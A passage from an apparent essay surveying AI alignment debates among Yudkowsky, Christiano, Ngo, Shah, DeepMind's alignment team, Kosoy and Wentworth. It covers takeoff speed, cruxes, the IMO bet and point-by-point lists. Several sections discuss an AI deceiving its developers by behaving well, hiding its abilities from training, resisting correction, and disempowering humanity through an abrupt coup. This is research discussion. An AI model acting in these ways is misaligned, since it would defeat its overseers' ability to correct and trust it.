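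Ngo doubted that intelligence and the pursuit of goals were so closely tied. A system trained mainly to predict things might understand the world better than people do while lacking much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He also argued that evolution did very little to adapt human brains to science but a lot to adapt them to gaining power over others. He inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

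Yudkowsky answered by analogy that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. He thought Ngo saw science and taking over the world as separate skills because Ngo did not know what they had in common.

When Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky conceded more. He thought a shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns from mathematical proofs. If proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, he said, building such an AI would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he didn't think that proving theorems had much in common with solving alignment. He had therefore said what would redirect his effort, but Ngo could not persuade him by pointing to a harmless AI that was brilliant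 at mathematics, because Yudkowsky's view already allowed for one.

### An argument about how to argue

Ngo then suggested that they look at what science and taking over the world have in common. "I feel like I haven't had much luck with trying to explain that," Yudkowsky replied. Instead, he said that even without the details, Ngo could recognize that people who lack a deep model of intelligence will think abilities are more separable than they are, and correct for this in advance.

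From there they spent much of the time on how to judge an abstract theory. Yudkowsky said that to understand what he meant by utility, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", such as working out dozens of times how to take money from someone who makes inconsistent choices. Ngo wanted some other sign that the theory was sound. MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series, reproduces an exchange on this from the public comments. Ngo wrote that hearing from Yudkowsky that something followed from consequentialism was much like hearing from George Soros that something followed from the theory of reflexivity. He couldn't tell whether the idea was precise enough to predict anything, so he asked for impressive predictions made in advance.

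Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but probability theory has led to no comparable discovery, and people are still right to rely on it. Ngo replied that he cared about predictions mainly because they help separate a clear concept from a suggestive metaphor. Both points are reasonable, but neither gave Ngo a way to check the claim about science and taking over the world.

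Secrecy made this harder, because a crux is of limited use when one person can't reveal the evidence for it. Yudkowsky said in October that some of his expectations rested partly on specific ideas he had about how to build AGI. Publishing them would help people build something dangerous if the ideas were right, and would prove nothing if they were wrong.

In the same session, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction on which they differed. Ngo thought AI without much general intelligence would become better at science than the least able people, and that it would be odd for such AI to get stuck in the narrow gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that it would get stuck below even the least able people. Ngo called this a strong prediction and looked for a way to test it on GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI the year before. He suggested having someone at the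 10th percentile of intelligence study an economics textbook for a month, then comparing that person's answers to basic questions about inflation and prices with the model's.

Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He said that for a fair comparison, the person should read something like a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then learn to write convincing ones. Ngo then imagined a future model that could competently debate an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this by repeating points it had read and still be unable to do science. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable, but that "it does make it harder to produce tests that we have opposing predictions on".

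Soares summed up the remaining disagreement as how useful "shallow" AI would become before something dangerous happened. That question is more precise than whether alignment is hard, and it would probably have served as a double crux if the participants had agreed on how to measure "useful" and "dangerous".

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to exchanging probabilities in September, when Ngo asked how likely it was that a "miracle", in Yudkowsky's term, would save humanity. Yudkowsky didn't find numbers helpful here and suspected that he would not publish one, but he agreed to say whether his was above or below 10%, and said it was below. Ngo had at first taken "miracle" to mean something with almost no chance of happening, but by then he had worked out that it meant any favourable surprise. He became much less confident about how far they disagreed about AI cognition.

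### Shah: would good behaviour carry over?

Shah joined in November, after writing a summary of the first debate for his newsletter. He needed a name for the argument, so he asked Yudkowsky what part it played in his thinking. It might be one of several independent reasons for pessimism, in which case losing it would make almost no difference. It might be the main reason, in which case refuting it would make a big difference. Or Yudkowsky might rarely think about it, and it had just happened to come up. This was a good way to look for a crux, since Lewis had argued that beliefs of the first kind are common and cruxes are rare. Shah added that if Yudkowsky couldn't say, he would call it the argument from that particular dialogue.

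Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful planning was frightening and that people would end up building AI capable of it. He traced his greater optimism to three disagreements:

- Many imperfect methods raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal. One is to have the AI only state its plans, so that any harmful plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people who carry it out. Such methods might hold until AI is capable enough for a pivotal act.
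- Powerful planning is dangerous only if the AI has a bad goal, and there was a real chance that AI would end up with a good enough goal without much effort on alignment.
- People would coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

Shah and Yudkowsky were having a mixed dispute, because their disagreements concerned two different terms in the formula for a project's value. The first disagreement was about the fraction of the threat that research can remove. The other two were about how big the threat would be without that research, which affects the threat's share of the total risk.

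Shah said he wished more of the earlier debate had been about whether narrow AI could do alignment research better than people, which looked to him like "a major crux". Ngo had found the same crux in the first sixteen minutes. Shah thought it lay behind the first of his three disagreements. He expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to powerful planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Yudkowsky replied to Shah's version that asking a weak, safe system to do work strong enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water".

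Shah's second disagreement leads to MIRI's stated topic for this log, the factors that make alignment generalise less readily than capabilities. An ability generalises when an AI system can use it in situations unlike those in its training. In Shah's summary of the pessimistic case, developers keep selecting the systems that do the most impressive things, which eventually favours general planning skill. But a system can plan well for almost any goal, so this selection does little to determine which goal it has.

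A reader had questioned this in the comments on the first log. The reader argued that if developers reward a system for competent answers while they can still understand them, competence will carry over to harder questions. The reader then asked why alignment wouldn't carry over too if developers also reward aligned answers, since people seem to pick up values from their surroundings as easily as facts.

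Another reader replied that the difference lay in the reward. Almost any complex, long-term reward encourages competence, because competence helps a system earn it. Very few rewards encourage exactly the values people want, and a system trained on one that is nearly right may still learn something else. The first reader noticed that power often changes people in a similar way and moved towards the pessimistic view.

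Much alignment research depends on who is right. If good behaviour carries over as well as ability does, people can learn a lot by training current models with human feedback and seeing where the training fails. If it doesn't, a method can succeed on every model people can safely test and then fail on the first dangerous one. Soares named this problem the sharp left turn in 2022.

Yudkowsky opened his live conversation with Shah with a theory of why other people were optimistic. He thought they described their hopes so abstractly that they never noticed when two of them conflicted. An optimist who is asked how powerful a helpful AI would be can picture it handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, can picture it giving a mathematician a hint. Yudkowsky said that MIRI was the only group that gave concrete examples, and also by far the most pessimistic.

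Researchers can avoid this mistake by naming the AI and the task they have in mind. But as an explanation of optimism in general, the mistake has the same weakness as Wentworth's claim that people flinch from hard problems, since neither shows that narrow AI can't do alignment research.

### Christiano: gradual progress or a surprise?

Christiano had argued in a 2018 article, "Takeoff Speeds", that AI would transform the world gradually. By MIRI's account, he told Yudkowsky that people essentially already had the technology for AGI in systems like GPT-3, and that its impact would grow steadily and predictably over the coming decades as they scaled up those systems. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody worked it out, AGI would probably come as a surprise and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

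The history of flight helped them see where they differed. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of AGI to the Wright brothers' first flight, a sudden event that nobody could have predicted by studying trends in earlier forms of transport. Cotra replied that on Christiano's view AI had already had its first flight, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that recognised images far better than its rivals. On this view, the present boom in AI was like the decades after the Wright brothers, when investment turned a feeble machine into an industry.

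They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Christiano's side had looked at many past technologies and found sudden leaps were rare when a lot of people were already trying to improve something. Shulman thought an unprecedented leap in software, arriving just as AI was starting to speed up its own development, would be an extra miracle. Yudkowsky did not believe bridge lengths had anything to do with AGI, and said he discussed them only to work out why the others thought they did.

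He blamed part of the trouble on Christiano's "nonconcrete cheerful writing", but Cotra doubted this. Shulman shared many of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, even though he thought catastrophe more likely than Christiano did and had also criticised Christiano for not being concrete enough.

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost anything, preferably something about AI. Cotra proposed choosing a basket of tests on which larger models had been improving steadily and betting on how many would break from the trend in the next two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because he and Christiano each thought his own view was the normal one that fitted current reality. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend, both men would predict that it would continue.

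They had more trouble with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky first thought the result, if real, flatly contradicted Christiano's view. One outside estimate was that the previous method would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold one year earlier, so another fourfold gain did not amaze him. His view was also about fields where many people compete, and hardly anyone had been working on this problem.

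Yudkowsky complained that he didn't know "how to point at a future event that you'd have strong opinions about". Whenever he tried, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. He admitted that his own view had a similar weakness, because he thought most of the future was unpredictable.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming out of mainstream research rather than some neglected area. In one of the clearest statements in the series, Christiano called this "definitely a load-bearing assumption". It is like Tyre's assumption that he is not on the moon, because if it failed, a great deal of evidence about crowded fields would become irrelevant. The clearest test would come only when AGI was close, but Christiano said he would start to doubt his view earlier if a clever idea from an uncrowded field led to a big commercial application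 of AI.

### What the answer would change

One reader finished two of these discussions and could not see why they mattered. The reader found the argument with Ngo clearly important, because if alignment is extremely hard, researchers should distrust approaches that look easy. But Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed to agree about most of that, and to disagree only about "what the world looks like shortly before the end". The reader thought Christiano would be doing the same research even if Yudkowsky were right.

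Another commenter replied with a list of practical differences. If AGI arrives as Yudkowsky expected, people won't have long to work with weaker versions and learn from mistakes. They will have to anticipate problems, so theory and good judgement matter more. Keeping discoveries secret also matters more, as do small groups, because one of them might build AGI first. If Christiano is right, the path to AGI is easy to see, experiments are informative, and early accidents will bring more people into alignment without much recruiting.

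Those differences are big enough to change how a funder divides a budget. Yudkowsky and Christiano may have ranked the risks roughly as the critic and the defender did in the invented dispute over two projects. But they argued about how to forecast technology, and left a commenter to connect their forecasts to research choices. The reader who had asked the question was grateful for the list and wanted to know how much of it Christiano would accept.

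### The reader survey

A reader of the "Takeoff Speeds" log set up a survey to find out whether it had changed anyone's mind. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1, complete agreement with Christiano, to 9, complete agreement with Yudkowsky, as they had been before reading the log and as they were afterwards. There were 35 responses:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 |
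| Median | 5 | 7 |

On average, respondents moved a little less than one point towards Yudkowsky. One commenter pointed out that these people had read the third log in a series from start to finish, looked through the comments and clicked on a link. Readers who had given up in confusion or boredom would mostly be missing. Even so, one respondent said the log had been so confusing that they hadn't changed their view at all.

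The result is also weak evidence of whose case was better. Another commenter asked why anyone would have moved towards Christiano, since "he made almost no arguments, and Eliezer made lots". Christiano had mostly been describing what each of them believed so that they could find a bet. Someone else observed that people who read a book arguing for a view tend to move towards it, although a careful reader would have expected good arguments and allowed for them beforehand.

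Not everyone moved that way. One reader thought Yudkowsky had avoided bets and made his theory impossible to refute. Another, who already mostly agreed with him, found little in the log that Yudkowsky hadn't said before and had hoped for a better rebuttal.

Survey respondents said which man they agreed with. Their answers may partly reflect how suddenly they expected AI to arrive, but someone could move from 5 to 7 without changing their view of which threats matter most or what research they would fund.

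### The Olympiad bet

The conversations led to one clear bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six hard problems over two days. In November 2021, a commenter noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal under a strict set of rules by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16%.

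Christiano at first thought AI was much more than five years from winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). After looking at old problems and the scores that earned medals, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of them. He set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). They bet for credit as forecasters rather than money.

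They had gone through several worse candidates. Yudkowsky had named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ended, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was close to ending, when winning would be of little use to him.

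In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the gold-medal threshold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Only Google had officially entered, and the Olympiad certified its result (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). OpenAI tested its model on the same problems, and three former medallists marked the proofs.

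Before the 2025 contest, Christiano had said in a statement on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, provided the system existed before the contest and kept to the time limits. A commenter under his original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

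*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called the outcome less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. He had agreed in advance that this would usually be problem six, with exceptions that did not apply in 2025. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem and an 8% chance of winning gold, and in 2025 it won gold without solving problem six.

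Christiano, who had competed in the Olympiad, blamed his early pessimism partly on a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also said that wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had probably kept his final figure too low. But he thought the bigger reason was that AI had progressed quickly, near the top tenth of the range he had expected.

He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from 30% to about 50%. If the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem, both probabilities would rise by less.

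Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, which means he had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had (16% against 8%). Someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, that person would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Seven wins like this one would move them from even odds to 99% in favour of Yudkowsky.

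Even a 2 to 1 update may be too large. A commenter thought about 1.05 to 1 was more sensible, since neither man had spent much time on the question. That would move someone from 50% to about 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

The result is weaker evidence about AI than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that that year's problems happened to be poorly suited to measuring progress. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the five they got right, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved.

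Christiano had warned from the start that the bet had little to do with the deeper dispute. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, few people had invested in it, and there was no long trend to extrapolate from. He and Yudkowsky also seemed optimistic about similar methods for it. Other questions would have told them more about whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, but "we weren't able to pick out a disagreement on any of them". After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

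Christiano's 20-point rise in the chance of a hard takeoff, or whatever smaller rise he settled on, is the part most relevant to choosing alignment research. A shift of that size in the share for sudden failure would have been nearly enough to make the defender in the invented dispute switch projects. But a hard takeoff is one way events could unfold, and the share for sudden failure also depends on what else could go wrong, so the two figures need not move together. Christiano's post did not say what he would work on differently if he lost. The medals also do not settle Ngo's crux, since Yudkowsky had told him in the first session that a shallow AI might do remarkable mathematics without being able to help with alignment.

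## Point-by-point written responses

In an agree-disagree response, a writer goes through someone else's claims one at a time and accepts or rejects each, with reasons. A numbered list makes concessions much easier to see than in the 2021 chat logs, where readers had to work out who had conceded what. The best-known examples in AI alignment all stem from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky published in June 2022.

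### Yudkowsky's 43 points

The first nine points of "AGI Ruin" describe the situation Yudkowsky thinks developers will face, the next 27 give technical reasons why alignment is hard, and the last seven concern the people working on it. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought nobody was on course to achieve even that.

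Point 38 is a streetlight charge. Yudkowsky wrote that almost everyone in AI safety was there "to tackle problems on which they can appear to succeed", and that an extra billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

He based the charge on two claims he had made in the chats. The first is that an AI weak enough to be harmless can't prevent a catastrophe, any more than a sponge can. The second is that methods tested on weak systems fail on powerful ones.

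Yudkowsky also expected many problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers, not to appear in safe conditions at all. If deception emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of the problems of very powerful AI will first appear after AI systems have started to deceive people. He allowed that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but he doubted that they would foresee all of them or that their solutions would still work when the real problems arose.

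In the formula for a project's value, this is the claim that research on safe, weak systems removes only a tiny fraction of the threat. Yudkowsky did not compare that threat with misuse or anything else, but someone as pessimistic as he was hardly needs to. If misaligned AGI has a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 10% chance, eliminating misuse would lower the total chance of catastrophe only from 99.1% to 99%.

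### Christiano's 19 agreements and 27 disagreements

Christiano replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them.

He accepted a good part of the streetlight charge. In his fourth agreement he wrote that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable research. He also gave a partial risk ranking, which few people in these debates had done. He thought AI deliberately disempowering humanity was much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies, and that there was a good chance it would happen through an abrupt coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI having a large impact.

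So both men had named the same broad threat and ranked it near the top. Four of their disagreements matter most for choosing what to research.

On the speed of takeoff, Christiano expected AI to improve AI through ordinary research, as people do, and to get gradually better at it. He saw no threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and the training would weed out any that held back. He therefore argued that before anyone has an AI that can design nanotechnology, they will have had one that could do something slightly less impressive.

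The next disagreement was about learning from early failures. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn before then, for example by building small models of alignment failures or setting standards for interpretability that nobody can yet meet. He worried that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

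Christiano also returned to the crux that Ngo and Shah had each found in the chats, whether AI can help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI to help in small ways, by generating ideas, spotting flaws in them and suggesting changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. Once it could double that pace, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

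Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the current state of the field. This reflected his more general complaint that Yudkowsky would find a flaw in one way of using a technique and conclude that the technique was hopeless. To show that, Yudkowsky would have to argue that no version future researchers might invent could work, which is a far stronger claim. Christiano did agree that interpretability was hard and that many people were too optimistic about it.

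The disagreements about experiments, AI assistance and interpretability all concern how much of the threat research can remove. Speed affects both this and how the risk divides between sudden and gradual failure. Christiano could therefore agree that much of the field was under the streetlight while denying that interpretability was. His own choice of work would have been a poor guide to his ranking, because he wrote that his research focused on cases where almost everything goes against us, though he thought much of the chance of survival came from easier cases.

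Two people could agree on every point in Christiano's list and still want to fund different things, because the list didn't include AI timelines. In the comments, Christiano guessed that there was a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. A reader who agreed with most of his points but expected AI sooner thought that raising the first figure to 50% would not change most of the 27 disagreements, but would mean fewer useful warnings, less progress on interpretability and a significantly higher chance of catastrophe.

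### What came back

Yudkowsky seems never to have answered Christiano's post with a list of his own, but he did join the discussion under it. When a reader mentioned having privately written a very similar set of disagreements with "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky asked why the reader had kept it private and said that people who think they have solutions should talk.

Christiano claimed that a report by his Alignment Research Center described at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones in "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky skimmed the report, couldn't find them in one place, and suggested that people collect such problems where others can look them over. Christiano pointed him to a long footnote where he had collected them.

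They made more progress on whether developers could build powerful AI by training it to imitate people. Yudkowsky agreed that they could, but said that in the limit this would produce an AI with its own goals that had worked out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that the important question was whether this would happen before or after the AI became superhuman. He said existing language models seemed to solve problems by imitating human problem-solving, and invited Yudkowsky to predict when that would change.

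The comments also led Christiano to retract a claim from his list. He had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood much of the world better than people do. A reader thought this a very high bar. Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong, though he still expected AI's contribution to be large compared with that of humans.

Some other misreadings went uncorrected at the time. Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's thirteenth point by saying that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, but Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in the same point. The pseudonymous writer lc noticed the mistake four years later, in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*. Christiano's objection about learning before the critical try has a similar weakness, because "AGI Ruin" concedes that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems.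 In both cases, they actually disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. A one-paragraph reply from Yudkowsky could have brought them to that question.

In a reply, Yudkowsky might also have said which of the 27 disagreements mattered to him. If he had lost the argument about interpretability, for example, he might have remained just as pessimistic for other reasons. Readers can learn Christiano's side of each point from his list, but not which points are cruxes for Yudkowsky.

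### Eight people rate the list

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the 43 claims in "AGI Ruin" on a five-point scale from agree to disagree, with "unclear" in the middle. Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, published the results on 12 August 2022 in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, with the raters' comments but without their names. The results later appeared in a collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), alongside the team's account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

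The team picked out 29 of the claims:

| | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | A sufficiently powerful unaligned AI could easily take over; training an AI hard on a goal does not give it that goal |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Someone must carry out a pivotal act; a world that survives would have a plan by now |
| Most controversial | 16 | Many problems will not appear at safe levels of ability; abilities generalise further than alignment; the field avoids the lethal problems |

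The last example is point 38, the streetlight charge. Two members wrote that they couldn't evaluate it because the answer depended on who counted as part of the field. This objection is sensible, and Christiano had avoided it by writing about "many" projects.

The ratings provide information that a single author's essay can't. The DeepMind team sided with Christiano about pivotal acts, but its members disagreed with one another about claims in the technical part of "AGI Ruin", which made up half the team's list of controversial claims. Someone who read only Christiano's post might have thought it represented most researchers who disagreed with Yudkowsky. The ratings also record agreement, which people seldom write essays about. The team largely accepted Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, runs counter to consequentialist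 reasoning.

But a rating may not show why someone chose it. All four people who commented on point 26 mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that discovering that an AI planned to kill everyone would not tell people how to build a stronger AI that had no such plan. One added that interpretability might keep developers from ending up with the dangerous AI at all. Another thought that such a discovery would massively change how AI companies and the public saw the danger. Each could agree with Yudkowsky's claim and still think interpretability was among the best things to work on.

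The team itself noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how bad it was for humanity. Many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team concluded that it would have been better to collect two scores, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, illustrated the difference in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI will have catastrophic goals by default, but that the arguments made such goals plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing them.

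The team also sorted each row of its table from agreement to disagreement, so no column shows a single rater's views. Suppose four of the eight raters accept one claim, four accept another, and a research plan makes sense only to people who accept both. The table would look the same whether the plan had four supporters or none. Readers can't recover anyone's risk ranking from the table, because a ranking depends on how one person's beliefs fit together.

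The team drew seven questions, which it called cruxes, from the most controversial claims. They include whether abilities will increase smoothly and whether AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes capable of advanced deception. These are good candidates, but a question that divides a team isn't necessarily a crux for anyone in it. The published results don't show whether a different answer would have changed what any of the eight people did.

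The post's summary ended with possible implications for the team's work, such as better monitoring of what AI systems can do and more research on interpretability. Krakovna wrote more than a year later that the team was working on basically all of them. Some of that work was already under way when the team did the ratings, so the ratings may have confirmed the team's plans more than they changed them. Krakovna had hoped that other groups would repeat the exercise, ideally with the two separate scores. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew, nobody ran the exercise.

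### Two camps and a reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed Christiano's list as part of a retrospective on 2022 posts at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. She saw a debate between two loose camps, and gave them silly names so that nobody would take them too seriously. "Prosers", such as Christiano, tend to be more optimistic, expect a slower takeoff, and prefer to reproduce problems in the lab and improve their solutions by trial and error. "Poets" tend to be more pessimistic, expect a faster takeoff, and prefer to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counted herself a Poet, but added that hardly anyone thinks either kind of research is worthless.

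As she describes it, the streetlight charge looks like a dispute about how to do science. Part of that dispute comes from disagreement about takeoff speed, since a fast takeoff leaves little time for trial and error. Kosoy thought this disagreement also explained several of Christiano's other points, including the one about using AI to help with alignment.

She also suggested a way in which smooth progress could lead to a sudden change. Christiano had used a model in which the speed of progress depends on the square of the level already reached. With a constant k for how effective a method of research is, the equation and its solution are:

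dx/dt = kx², so x = 1 / (k(T − t))

Here x is the level of AI, t is time, and T is the date at which x becomes infinite in the model. Kosoy proposed always taking the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI built specifically to improve itself.

Suppose k is 1 and T is year 20 for ordinary help, while k is 5 and T is year 12 for self-improvement. At the start, ordinary help gives a level of 1/20 and self-improvement gives 1/60. The curves meet in year 10, when both give 1/10. The level doesn't jump then, but progress becomes five times as fast, and two years remain instead of ten. Someone who had studied the first ten years carefully would have found a smooth trend and no sign of the change. Kosoy did not claim to know this would happen, and she expected very powerful AI to take longer to arrive than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

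But speed does not explain the whole difference between the camps. Kosoy believed that experiments were most valuable when people had a solid theory for interpreting and extrapolating them, and that deep learning had no such theory. That would be a reason to do theory even if takeoff were slow. A Poet and a Proser could agree completely about which threats matter and still disagree about how much they can learn from experiments on today's models, so this part of the dispute would remain under the swap test.

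Yudkowsky answered this review in a short comment. Kosoy had called him a typical Poet, and he rejected the label because he didn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He advised humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to stop building more powerful AI and first make people more intelligent. Kosoy amended her text to say that he was only "sort-of" a Poet.

The critic in the invented dispute had hopes for the theory project, but Yudkowsky evidently expects almost nothing from either theory or oversight. Persuading him that gradual failure is the main danger wouldn't make him want to fund oversight, and moving the grant to theory wouldn't satisfy him. His charge against safe, weak research is an argument for stopping, though it is easy to mistake for an argument for a different research programme.

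### Wentworth looks for one difference

A list of 27 disagreements may have only a few causes. In June 2024, six months before he made his own streetlight charge, Wentworth published two posts in which he tried to find them. He imagined two people's beliefs about the world as copies of the same computer program, identical except that one setting is 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. That single difference can make the programs give different answers almost everywhere. Wentworth calls such a difference a delta, meaning a small change to one person's beliefs that, once its consequences have spread, reproduces most of the other person's views.

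Unlike a crux, a delta has to account for most of the disagreements at once, and one person can look for it alone. Wentworth changed the setting in his own beliefs and checked whether the resulting views resembled the other person's. He did not claim that the other person would accept this description of their thinking.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth thought was probably true. The hypothesis is that very different minds looking at the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, so an AI would have something like our concepts of a tree or a person. Members of the DeepMind team had already split over the related claim in "AGI Ruin" that AI thinks in utterly alien terms. One of them rejected that claim because natural abstraction seemed likely to be right.

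If the hypothesis fails badly, nobody can express human values in the AI's own terms. The AI can't reliably follow instructions, because it has no accurate concept of what the words mean. An AI that wants to keep humans around will have its own idea of a human and may replace us with something that fits that idea better. Interpretability will find rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth thought a 99% chance of catastrophe was entirely reasonable in such a world. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is right about this at about 10–20%.

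That figure helps in valuing research. If Wentworth thought a project would remove 2% of a threat, but only in worlds where AI shares our concepts, he should expect it to remove 1.6% to 1.8% overall. Someone 90% sure the hypothesis fails would expect it to remove 0.2%.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments and accepted only part of the diagnosis. He wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had thoughts about electrons. He expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", because an AI might have nothing like effort. He said corrigibility and human values are full of such concepts. But he guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that developers could use machine learning to point an AI in any direction they intended, even if it had the right concepts. Wentworth answered that he shared this doubt and that most of his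 hopes did not depend on that kind of training.

Two short comments narrowed the difference from all concepts to those that depend on the thinker, and ruled out another explanation that Yudkowsky had thought more important. Wentworth probably could not have learned either of these things on his own.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth chose as the delta the belief that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Christiano had written in his reply to "AGI Ruin" that this holds in almost every field of research. If he is right, people can hand alignment research to AI and check the results.

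Wentworth thought people were much worse at checking than Christiano believed. He guessed that most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator, were bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers don't fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expected people who delegate alignment to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know what to look for. He put about zero probability on Christiano being right, though he thought outsourcing most alignment work had a significant chance of succeeding.

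He then connected the same belief to takeoff. If users can't tell good software from bad, a lot of bad software will survive, and the first AI systems that write better algorithms than people will find huge improvements that people missed. That would make progress jump. If checking is easy, people will already have found most of those improvements, and progress will be smoother.

One belief can thus change both a person's risk ranking and their estimate of what a project would achieve. This matters for the critic who holds the 70/20/10 ranking and also thinks that the oversight project would remove only 0.1% of gradual failure. Suppose this critic comes to believe that checking is easy, and so raises the 0.1% to 2% and also moves 40 points from sudden to gradual failure:

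| What the critic changes | Theory project | Oversight project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| Only the ranking | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| Only the estimate for oversight | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Both | 0.9% | 1.25% |

The critic changes sides only in the last case. Separate arguments about ranking and effectiveness would each look like a failure, but a single argument about checking could succeed.

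Commenters doubted that household goods were a good test. One pointed out that anyone could find ways to improve a product given enough time, so Wentworth needed to say how much time he meant. Another said that the closest thing to AI systems debating alignment was people debating alignment, and that Wentworth and Christiano had both watched that debate for years and seen how rarely it ended in agreement. This commenter thought air conditioners and keyboards were unlikely to settle the dispute if that evidence hadn't, and suspected that the two really differed over what would happen once the debaters were superhuman. Wentworth agreed that his view was very testable but said that testing it would take a lot of work, because it makes weak predictions about many things instead of precise ones about a few.

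He had given Yudkowsky's delta a probability of 10–20% and Christiano's a probability close to zero. An argument about checking had almost no chance of changing his mind, so by Lewis's method for choosing topics, he should have spent his time talking to Yudkowsky.

### The list four years later

By April 2026, people could compare some of the claims with AI systems that did not exist when Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote. That month lc, who is not an alignment researcher, reread "AGI Ruin" and, having found no direct reappraisal since 2022, published *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*. In the post, lc ticked many of the points and still agreed with most of them, but had a much lower opinion of the overall case than before.

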